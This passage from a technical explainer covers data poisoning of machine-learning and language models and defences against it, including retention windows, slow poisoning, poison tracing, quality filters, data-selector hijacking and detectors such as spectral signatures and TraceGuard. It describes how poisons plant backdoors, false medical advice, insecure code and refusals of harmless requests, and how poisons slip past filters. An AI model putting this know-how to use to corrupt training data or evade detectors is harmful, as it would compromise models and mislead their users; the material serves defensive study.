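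For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in a random order over 24 hours. Because editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, the researchers estimated that this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single false edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors would catch 90% of vandalism in that time, compared with 50% in five minutes. Neither method would catch false edits that look correct to editors, and attackers could target languages with fewer moderators.

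Storing data for longer before using it gives honest people more time to notice a problem, and it is safe as long as hashes protect the stored copy.

### How far back should retraining look?

Many systems retrain on a moving window, such as the past three months of data. A shorter window removes old poisoned records sooner, but it also makes each recent record, poisoned or not, a larger share of the training data.

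Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this trade-off for a simple detector. The detector averages past records to find a centre and flags any new record more than a distance $r$ (the radius) from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target record far outside this limit, so they submit records just inside it, all in the direction of the target. Each one moves the centre a little closer to the target.

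In the simplest version of a fixed window, each new record moves the centre $1/n$ of the way towards itself, where $n$ is the window size. A poison at distance $r$ therefore moves it by $r/n$. To move the centre by $D$ radii, the attacker needs $m = nD$ poisons. If the detector keeps everything, $n$ grows with every new record and the steps get smaller. The attacker then needs about

$$m \approx n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

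where $n$ is the number of records at the start. With 1,000 records, this gives:

| Distance the centre must move | Poisons needed, fixed window | Poisons needed, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10 radii | 10,000 | 22 million |

These figures assume that all the new records come from the attacker. Otherwise, honest records pull the centre back. If a share $\nu$ of new records is poisoned, the effects of the poisoned and honest records balance when the centre has moved by $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. An attacker who supplies 5% of the records can shift the fixed-window detector by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. A contributor cap may therefore matter more than the length of the window. The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest record, which Kloft and Laskov call somewhat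 unrealistic.

Keeping all the data has a drawback too, because the detector adapts slowly when normal behaviour changes. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* cites a study of one industrial test system in which such changes made a detector trained on older data useless. Retraining solved that problem but gave attackers an opportunity to poison the model.

### Poisoning a detector slowly

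An attacker can take advantage of regular retraining by changing the data so gradually that each new batch looks normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the poisoning of detectors that learn a computer network's usual traffic pattern. The attacker adds a little extra traffic and increases the amount each week. Each retrained detector tolerates slightly more, until one fails to notice the real attack.

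*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same group, found that slow poisoning needed much less added traffic than a quick attack and only moderately more time. In the group's early results, adding an average of 10% to traffic on the targeted links raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 24%. When the attacker instead increased traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%.

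A short retention window may make slow poisoning harder to notice, because last week's data already contains some of the shift. Keeping an older model, or a small set of older data that staff have checked, would give the defender a baseline. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, also look for changes in behaviour by comparing a model with a baseline, in their case a model trained to imitate another. They planted backdoors in network-intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. Attackers who need so little poison may have no reason to spread it over several weeks.

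The evidence on slow poisoning of industrial systems is mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes a successful attack on a detector that retrains only on data that hasn't set off an alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that a detector of the same general type resisted poisoning for all ten attacks tested. According to the first paper, attackers who don't know the retraining schedule have to inject their poisons several times, so irregular retraining dates could make this attack harder, much as copying Wikipedia's pages in a random order would make them harder to poison.

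### Keeping old models instead of old data

A defender can keep data for only a short time and still use what earlier models learned from it. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a defence that limits the harm from an attack based on how long the attack lasts rather than how many poisoned samples it uses. The method trains a new model in each period on recent data only, then takes a majority vote among the latest models.

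Suppose the hospital trains a model every month on the past three months of records, and the latest 24 models vote. An attacker who submits false records for one month can affect at most three models, because only three use that month's data. In general, an attack that lasts $\tau$ months affects at most $\tau + 2$ models, however many records the attacker submits. If all 24 models initially agree, an attack lasting up to nine months cannot change the result. With only 12 models, the limit would be three months.

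The hospital could delete each record after three months and keep only the models. But each model would learn from much less data, and the older models might be out of date. In Wang and Feizi's test set of news headlines, most of the 41 categories appeared in only some of the 71 months. The guarantee also depends on reliable dates. An insider who could backdate records, or alter records from several periods before the hospital used them, could affect more models than would be expected from the attack's length.

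### Tracing a poison after an attack

Investigators often need the data that a retention limit would delete. Shan and colleagues developed a method for finding the poisoned training data behind a known mistake, such as a malware classifier labelling a malicious file as safe. The method requires the misclassified file, the model's output, the model and the full training set.

Poisons usually work as a group, so removing any single one may make almost no difference. Shan and colleagues sort the training records into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters. They use a fast approximation to estimate how the model would behave without a given cluster. If the mistake doesn't depend on that cluster, they treat its records as harmless and set them aside. They repeat this until only the suspected poisons remain.

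They tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. If the hospital had 100 poisoned records in its data, the method would miss about three and wrongly flag one or two clean ones. An older technique, which estimates each record's influence separately, scored below 69% on both measures in one image test. On a larger dataset, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

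These results assume that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the data and has no access to other parts of the training process. The method also traces only the attack behind the observed mistake, so it could miss poisons that serve a different purpose.

Finding the poisoned data doesn't reveal who supplied it. Without provenance records, the hospital may be able to remove the data but not fix the weakness that let it in.

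*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of investigation to federated learning, where the organiser doesn't hold the raw data. The method starts with a misclassified input and looks for the participants responsible. Jia and colleagues tested it on five datasets and against attackers who adapted to it.

A retention limit that starts when a hospital collects a record can run out too early. Suppose the hospital deletes records after 12 months, but a doctor discovers a suspicious prediction 18 months after the model's training. The model is still in use, but the hospital has deleted the data that could explain the prediction. It would be safer to base the limit on when the hospital retires the last model trained on that data.

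### Effects that outlast the data

Deleting a poisoned record doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it, so the model keeps what it learned. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but it may do so slowly. The hospital could delete every poisoned record on schedule and still be using a compromised model years later. If it builds a new model on top of the old one, the new model may be compromised too.

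The simplest remedy is to train a replacement model from scratch without the poisoned data, which requires enough clean data. If the hospital has deleted the original dataset, it must collect a new one or start from a model that predates the attack. Keeping old models makes the second option possible, provided the hospital knows when the attack began.

### What to keep and what to delete

A reasonable compromise is to delete the working copies that staff and software use every day, but keep hashes, provenance records and a sealed copy of the training data. The sealed copy would be encrypted and offline, and opening it could require two people's approval. This preserves what an investigator would need and leaves fewer places where someone could alter the data.

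| What the hospital keeps | Tracing poisons | Retraining without them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Very difficult | Needs new data |
| Hashes and provenance records | Can list everything a suspect source supplied | Needs the original data from elsewhere |
| Hashes, provenance records and a sealed copy | Can test the records and trace their sources | Possible if enough honest data remains |

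The middle option works best when someone else has a reliable copy. If an outside laboratory still has its test results, the hospital can ask for them again and use the hashes to confirm that they haven't changed. This would not work for survey answers that nobody else kept.

The hospital can delete a record without breaking an append-only log if the log contains hashes and the records themselves sit in a separate store. The NSA guidance accepts that organisations may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant.

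The sealed copy still contains all the sensitive information, and encryption doesn't protect it if an intruder also obtains the keys. If the chance of a breach is 0.05% a month, a tenth of the earlier tampering risk, it still comes to 3% over five years. Keeping a sealed copy may also conflict with legal limits on storage.

Hashes and provenance records also carry some privacy risk. If a record contains only a birth date and a diagnosis code, someone could hash every plausible combination until one matched the stored hash. Including a key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Provenance records may identify the patients who supplied the data, so the hospital should restrict access to those records too.

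Deleting even the sealed copy would remove the most complete source of the training records, but some privacy risk would remain because, as Staab and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes extract records from a model. When the hospital retires the last model trained on the data, it could set a deletion date that leaves enough time to investigate late reports of suspicious behaviour.

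## Do ordinary quality checks catch poisoned data?

Ordinary quality checks catch poisoned data that looks like a mistake, such as impossible values, repeated entries and obviously wrong labels. They miss most poisoned data that looks like good data, and some automated checks can be more likely to keep it than clean data. Careful human review can find some of what the software misses, but it is practical only for fairly small datasets.

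### Format checks and deduplication

Schema validation checks that each record has the right fields and that each field holds the right kind of value. Range validation rejects values outside set limits, such as a patient age of 430. These limits can sometimes block the attack described earlier, in which one record takes control of a linear model. Neither check stops a false diagnosis of "no disease", because that is a permitted value.

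For computer code, the closest equivalent is to check that each file follows the rules of its language and uses libraries that exist. Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty code does well on these checks. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.7% of it was syntactically valid. Only 3.0% referred to libraries that their software couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack, a curated collection of real code.

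Deduplication removes repeated records, so it works against an attacker who submits the same poison many times. One home-made crawler trap served a few pages at many addresses, and removing duplicates would cut its 179 archived copies to 55. But Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its archived pages were different. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication did not affect whether planted comments survived. If deduplication removes many clean duplicates and no poisoned records, the proportion of poisoned records rises.

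### Checking the labels

Label-error detection typically trains a model on part of the data, predicts labels for the rest, and flags records whose given label looks unlikely. This should catch many randomly flipped labels because they differ from the labels on similar clean records. In the thesis *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data*, Müller (2022) presents a method for finding labels that are wrong at random, whether through carelessness or an attack. Müller treats attackers who choose which records to change as a separate problem and proposes other defences against them. Such attackers can pick borderline cases, where a wrong label is believable.

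Another common check is to have several people label each record and compare their answers. Suppose 10% of the hospital's annotators are working together to plant false labels. If one person labels each record, they control 10% of the labels. If three randomly chosen people vote, the attackers need at least two of the three, which happens for

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$$

of records. That is a large reduction, and an annotator who keeps disagreeing with colleagues will stand out. But in a dataset of 100,000 records, the attackers would still control about 2,800 labels, which could be enough for a backdoor.

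Clean-label poisons pass both checks because the annotators all agree on the label and the label is correct. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, notes that these attacks pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

A misleading pattern in a dataset can go unnoticed even when nobody has tampered with the labels. In a leading dataset for detecting fake speech, Müller found that the amount of silence in a recording helped to predict whether the speech was real. Models could use this shortcut, so researchers had systematically overestimated how good their detectors were. The pattern was accidental, but a clean-label backdoor relies on the same kind of misleading link between an irrelevant detail and a label.

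### Quality filters

Quality filters, such as Dolma 3's rules and classifier, are good at removing crude poisons. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poison as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

Poisoned data that reads like normal text or code is much harder to filter out. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering also left the share of defective files almost unchanged, at about two-thirds, because the filters checked the code's form and not whether it worked correctly.

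The filters used to build the web datasets C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, respectively. The FineWeb and DCLM-baseline filters also rejected nearly all genuine technical documentation, keeping only 0.3% and 0.2% of it, so their high rejection rates are weak evidence that they can detect poison. Most of the rejected poisons failed a rule about how many words contain letters, which does not test whether the text is true. Such rules are also easy to satisfy. For text from crawler traps, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

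Anomaly filters, which look for unusual examples, don't necessarily do better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several of them, and a language model acting as a judge, on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 honest maths examples. Most set-ups found no poisons. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of flagged records that are poisons. A perfect score is 1. The researchers set the anomaly filters to flag about 2% of the data, or roughly 100 records. At that setting, an F1 of 0.378 means finding about 38 of the poisons and wrongly flagging about 65 honest records.

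### How many records must a person read?

Suppose a reviewer reads $n$ records chosen at random from a dataset of $N$ records, $P$ of which are poisons. The chance of seeing at least one poison is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{P}{N}\right)^n$$

To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read about $3N/P$ records. With 250 poisons, this gives:

| Records in the dataset | Reviews needed | Time at one minute per review |
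|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 600 | 10 hours |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 200 hours |
| 100 million | 1.2 million | 20,000 hours |

A small dataset helps the defender most clearly by making manual review feasible. One person can review 600 examples in two days, but reviewing 1.2 million would take about ten years of full-time work. If a backdoor needs roughly 250 poisoned examples at any dataset size, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker must also poison a much larger share of a small dataset.

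The benefit depends on the number of poisoned records staying the same as the dataset shrinks. Randomly removing records from an already poisoned dataset leaves the poison rate unchanged, so the reviewer must read about as many records as before to find a poisoned one.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a poisoned example. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the number of reviews needed rises tenfold, to about 6,000 for the dataset of 50,000. Manual review cannot catch a clean-label poison that looks normal to any human.

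False alarms also become a problem in large datasets. In each row of the table, the reviewer would expect to find about three poisoned records. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of honest records, the smallest dataset produces about six false alarms, which someone can investigate, while the largest produces 12,000.

Finding one poisoned record doesn't remove the other 249. To find the rest, someone would have to read every record, which would take one person about five months for a dataset of 50,000, or trace the first one to its source and check everything else that came from there.

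### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

False statements in well-written text are hard for quality filters to catch, and a reviewer may need expert knowledge to spot them. In the medical experiment mentioned earlier, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much harm such text could do (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). They used GPT-3.5 to write fake medical articles containing harmful advice, then replaced part of The Pile, a popular training set, with these articles. The technology news site TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics across general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

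The researchers first trained six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters, using fake articles for 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. They then tried much lower rates. The lowest rate that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. That is about a million poisoned tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of the average length. (A summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, implies that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but they trained their own models.)

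The effect at the lowest poisoning rate was small. A physician's summary by Carew puts the increase in inaccurate responses at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038, only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Carew also notes that the study used a single training dataset.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on medical benchmarks made up of multiple-choice exam questions. To measure harm, people read hundreds of passages that the models had written about particular medical topics. The benchmarks probably missed the harm because they cover so many topics. MedMCQA, for example, spans more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so few of its questions would have touched on anything the attackers had targeted. Models this small may also have scored low even without poisoning, leaving little room for their scores to fall.

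The researchers tried to repair the models in three ways: instructing them to follow medical evidence, giving them relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning them on medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm, though the first two may have been less effective because the models had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each consist of two concepts and their relationship, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Theirs contained 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts. GPT-4 broke each passage into claims of this form, and another program looked for the closest match in the graph. The system marked any claim the graph didn't support as potentially harmful.

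The screening system caught 91.9% of harmful passages. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a precision of 80.3%, meaning about four in five flagged passages were harmful, and an overall accuracy of 78.1%. These figures imply that roughly 70% of the test passages were harmful and that the system also flagged about half of the harmless ones.

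The researchers used the graph to check models' output, not their training data. In a training set where nearly all the medical text is unpoisoned, a filter with the same error rates would discard about half of that text. The system can't distinguish a true statement that is missing from the graph from a false one, so it would be especially likely to discard recent discoveries.

The graph also has to be trustworthy. Its makers extracted the facts automatically from published medical research. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether someone could corrupt such graphs with text from a language model.

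### When attackers write for the selector

Developers often use a program called a selector to score every record and keep only the best ones for fine-tuning. If attackers can predict the scores, they can write poisons that the selector will rank above honest data. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*. Their attacker supplied 9–10% of the records and used a copy of the selector to adapt them. The selector then kept the top 15% of all records.

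One study measured how much selection concentrates the poison by dividing the poison rate after selection by the rate before. A value above 1 means selection increased the share of poisoned data.

| Planted behaviour | Selector | Change in poison rate | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 times | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 times | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
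| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 times | Truthfulness score fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 times | Truthfulness score fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 times | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not tested |

The change in poison rate equals the share of poisons selected divided by the share of all records selected. Since the selector keeps 15% of records, the highest possible value is $1/0.15$, or 6.67. DEITA reached this value for the insecure-code poisons, which means it selected all of them. In the first row, IFD selected about 91% of the poisons, which made up more than half of the fine-tuning data.

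No selector in the table is safe in general. DEITA resisted the refusal attack but failed badly on code, while IFD did the reverse. In the false-facts test, using larger, more capable scoring models raised the concentration of poisoned data from 2.84 to 7.04 times. In a separate refusal test, choosing the same number of records at random cut refusals from 19% to 1%.

Stricter selection can increase the share of poisoned data. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 1,900 clean examples with 100 harmful ones that looked high-quality. When the selector discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90 of the harmful examples, raising their share of the dataset from 5% to over 45%.

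Active learning has a similar weakness. In active learning, people label only the unlabelled records for which a model's predictions are least certain. In one test on small photographs, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that this method selected up to 81% of the available clean-label poisons, compared with about 12% for random selection. The labellers would see nothing wrong, because the labels are correct.

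### Defending the selector

Ren and colleagues' defence, CONCERT, ranks every record with two selectors whose rankings tend to differ, then uses the worse of the two ranks. A poison written to score well with one selector will usually score poorly with the other. CONCERT reduced the concentration of insecure-code poisons from 6.67 times to zero and that of false facts from 3.59 to 0.67 times. It also kept 96% of the valuable clean records in the false-facts test and 90% in the code test. Replacing the first selector with the second would have kept only 51% and 60%, respectively.

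The defence still worked when attackers knew both selectors and chose their best poisons accordingly. However, the researchers didn't test attackers who write new poisons specifically to get past both. Some pairs of selectors gave no protection, so a developer can't pick just any second selector.

Developers often build image datasets by having software choose pictures from the web without human labels, so these datasets need a different kind of check. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes screening the chosen images before training. An existing model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to tell normal images from altered ones. The best version performed well on three datasets with 176,200 images in total, including two whose images it hadn't trained on. It was weaker against a type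 of attack that makes the smallest alteration needed to fool a model.

These tests were easier than real screening would be. Half the images in the main test sets were altered, whereas in practice only one image in 100,000 may be poisoned. The classifier had also learned from examples of the main attack. Gupta and Passerone altered the images to fool a model that had already finished training, and did not show that training on them would corrupt a new model. They also did not test whether an attacker could get the software to select poisoned images over normal ones.

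### Records of who approved what

Dataset documentation describes where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and its known faults. Change control adds a history of who added, edited or approved each record, when, and why. The hospital could also require a second person to approve any change to a diagnosis. An insider would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague to alter a diagnosis through the normal system.

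These records reduce the work of other checks, though like hashes and signatures, they can't show that the data was true to begin with. In the earlier hospital example, 100 of the 100,000 records were poisons, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. All the poisons came from the online survey, which supplied 20,000 records. If the hospital has recorded each record's source, the reviewer can start with the survey and needs to read only about 600.

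There is little direct evidence that such records catch manipulation, but Ren and colleagues provide some. CONCERT includes an audit that compares the number of records selected from each supplier with the number expected by chance. If a selector keeps 15% of all records, it should select about 150 from a supplier of 1,000. If it selected 600, chance would not explain the difference.

The audit works well when all the poisons come from one supplier, but an attacker can weaken it by spreading them across several suppliers. With six suppliers, the stricter version detected the attack in only 28.5% of false-facts tests and 17.25% of insecure-code tests. A supplier with unusually good data would also trigger the audit, so someone has to read the records before deciding whether to drop the supplier.

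## How can a dataset be audited for deliberate manipulation?

An auditor can search a dataset with poison detectors, the best of which have removed nearly every poison in tests against known attacks. None works against every attack, because each relies on an assumption about how poisons differ from clean data. A detector that raises many false alarms can still be useful for cleaning a dataset, but its results are a poor basis for accusing a contributor.

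### Why every detector needs an assumption

A backdoor can look just like ordinary data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the label "cat", so the attack added no false labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat.

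Some triggers occur in a dataset without an attacker planting them. In CIFAR-10, antlers are so strongly linked to the label "deer" that adding them to a picture of something else makes a model more likely to classify it as a deer. A detector with no further information cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one like this.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector that assumes nothing about the attacker cannot work in general, unless the data can take only a few different values. They stress that detectors can still succeed in specific situations.

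### Outlier removal

The simplest audits assume that poisoned records look unusual. An analyst turns each record into a list of numbers, calculates the average for each label, and removes the records furthest from their label's average. This doesn't require a trained model, but it works much better with some trusted data, because poisoned records can shift the average. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out that without trusted data, an attacker who controls 30% or more of the dataset can even use this type of defence to their advantage.

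Poisoned examples can also look more typical than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports tests of a filter that removes text with high perplexity. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisons in one dataset and none in two others. In a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones, probably because real tweets are messy. Removing the most predictable text instead would have caught more of these poisons, but it would miss a backdoor made of gibberish.

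### Testing each record's effect on accuracy

An early method for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains one model with a given record and one without it, then compares their accuracy on trusted test data. If the record lowers accuracy, the developer leaves it out.

Testing each record with a separate training run works only if each poisoned record noticeably harms the model's performance on ordinary inputs by itself. As Chen and colleagues point out, the method therefore misses backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged. It is also slow. If each run took one minute, testing 100,000 records would take about 69 days.

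Khaddaj and colleagues describe a later defence with the weaker assumption that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean inputs. It did well against a range of backdoors, but clean-label poisons can get past it because the model may learn something useful from them.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisons in what a trained network has learned rather than in the raw data. Their method works as follows:

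1. Train a neural network on the untrusted dataset.
2. For each label, run all the records through the network and save each record's representation, which is the list of numbers that one of the last layers produces.
3. Subtract the label's average representation from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most (the top singular vector, $v$).
5. Score each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
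6. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of record $x_i$ and $\hat{R}$ is the label's average, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

A network that has learned a backdoor relies heavily on the trigger, so even a single odd pixel can greatly change its representation of an image. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation directly to the images, the signal was too weak to detect.

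The method was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, by adding 250 or 500 poisons to one label. In the main results, the backdoor initially worked on 74% to almost 100% of test images with the trigger. The method left at most 57 poisons and often none. After retraining, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

The developer must guess the maximum number of poisoned images, because the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. If the guess is 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is about 7% of the dataset.

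Detection also gets harder as poisons become rarer. Suppose poisons make up a share $\varepsilon$ of a label's records, and their average representation is a distance $\Delta$ from the honest average. They add about $\varepsilon\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction, which must stand out from the natural variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

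where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the required distance is about $11\sigma$, but at 0.05% it is about $110\sigma$. The proof doesn't rule out success at shorter distances, but it suggests that 250 poisons are much easier to find among 5,000 records than among 500,000.

As with manual review, collecting less data could make an audit more effective, but randomly deleting records from an already poisoned dataset would not.

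Researchers still use spectral signatures to detect poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that work with computer code. Every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Clustering activations

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, also starts by training a network on the suspect data. It relies on the idea that a network can give two records the same label based on different features. If an attacker takes images of stop signs with stickers on them and labels them as speed-limit signs, the network identifies real speed-limit signs by their usual features, but the poisoned images by the combination of stop sign and sticker.

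The developer saves the activations (the numbers that the last hidden layer produces) for every training record, groups them by label, and compresses them into fewer dimensions. A standard algorithm, k-means, then splits each label's records into two clusters. It does this even when the data is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

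- **Size:** clean data tends to split roughly in half, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- **Fit:** a silhouette score measures how distinct the two clusters are. A high score suggests poisoning.
- **Retraining:** the developer trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the records in that cluster. If the new model calls most of the "speed-limit" signs stop signs, their labels are probably false.

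A person can check a whole cluster at once by looking at a mosaic of its images or at their average. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned records almost always fell into a different cluster from the clean ones.

The method struggles with subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean records don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues' method did find such poisons, so the choice of detector can matter even for the same dataset. The retraining test may miss clean-label poisons, because a new model would probably assign them the labels they already have. According to NIST's taxonomy (2025), neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

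### Influence estimates

An influence estimate approximates how much a training record affects a model's output for a particular input. It helps investigators trace poisoned records after an incident, when they have a bad prediction to start from. Tran and colleagues note that a routine audit for backdoors has no such starting point.

Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem by studying how training records affect the model's output on similar records. They put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, gave those images the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. They could then compare models that had seen different numbers of red squares. If $g(k)$ is the average output on images with a feature when the training set contains $k$ such images, the strength of the feature is

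$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector assumes that the attacker's backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and flags the records that contain it. A feature's strength is how much one more example containing it changes the model's output. If a legitimate feature were stronger than the trigger, the detector would flag legitimate records. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such a feature would itself make a better trigger than the attacker's. Few developers could train 100,000 models to measure feature strength for an audit, so the detector uses an approximation that needs less computation.

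### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model whether each record looks suspicious. This requires no trusted data and no model trained on the suspect dataset, but it can only catch manipulation that is visible in individual records.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested a judge that assessed whether each example suited the task, answered the question and was safe, among other criteria. The judge caught 4.1% of the poisons, and only 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisons. Poisons made up about 1.9% of the dataset, so flagging records at random would have done at least as well. The poisons looked like ordinary maths examples, which left the judge little basis for flagging them.

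The study's best result, the F1 score of 0.378 mentioned earlier, came from running CVDD, an anomaly detector that learns patterns in normal text, on the answers. It found nothing in the questions. The developer would not have known in advance which part of the text to check.

| Method | Assumption about poisons | Model trained on the suspect data? | Trusted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | They look unusual | No | Very helpful |
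| Accuracy testing | Each one lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs | Yes, for every record tested | Yes, for testing |
| Spectral signatures | They have very different representations from honest records with the same label | Yes | No |
| Activation clustering | They form a distinct cluster within a label | Yes | No |
| Influence estimates | Their trigger is the strongest feature | Yes, usually many | No |
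| Language model as judge | Individual records look wrong | No | No |

### TraceGuard: looking for shared patterns

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what poisons must do rather than how they look. A small number of poisons can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they probably have something in common. The method filters image-text datasets without needing trusted data, a model trained on the suspect dataset, or a guess at the poison rate.

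If an attacker adds the same brand name to the captions of many unrelated photos, the captions will resemble each other more than the photos do. TraceGuard uses existing models to find each record's ten closest matches by image and by text, then measures six features. Four compare the image matches with the text matches. The other two measure how often a phrase appears in the dataset, and whether deleting it would make the record's text more like the text of similar images.

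Honest records can also score highly on any one feature, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place a record in their top 10%:

$$a_i = \sum_{v=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\{r_v(i) \geq 0.9\}$$

Here $r_v(i)$ is the record's percentile in ranking $v$, and each term is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. TraceGuard then looks for a cutoff that separates records with high counts from the rest. If the suspicious records share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, TraceGuard can use it to find poisoned records it missed and avoid flagging legitimate ones.

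Li and colleagues compared filters on 19 attack configurations:

| Filter | Poisons removed, average | Poisons removed, worst and best | Honest records removed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (how well image and text match) | 36.5% | 0% to 100% | 4.6% |
| VDC (a model used as a judge) | 46.9% | 0% to 99.2% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 90.0% to 100% | 5.4% |

When models were trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. But a high detection rate didn't always stop the attack. In one configuration, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test of that attack, removing every poison cut its success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to succeed.

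It also failed to find one attack's poisons at each of the four tested poison rates below 5%, although it caught them all in the main comparison. This is a serious limitation for web-scale datasets, where a few hundred poisons may be a tiny share of the data.

When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on clean datasets, it still removed 5–10% of the records, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources. The method can therefore help clean a dataset but can't establish that anyone has poisoned it.

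### Finding 250 poisons among 100 million records

Suppose a dataset has 100 million records, of which 250 are poisons. A detector catches 90% of the poisons (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest records. It flags 225 poisons and about 100,000 honest records, so the share of flagged records that are poisons (its precision) is

$$\frac{225}{225 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

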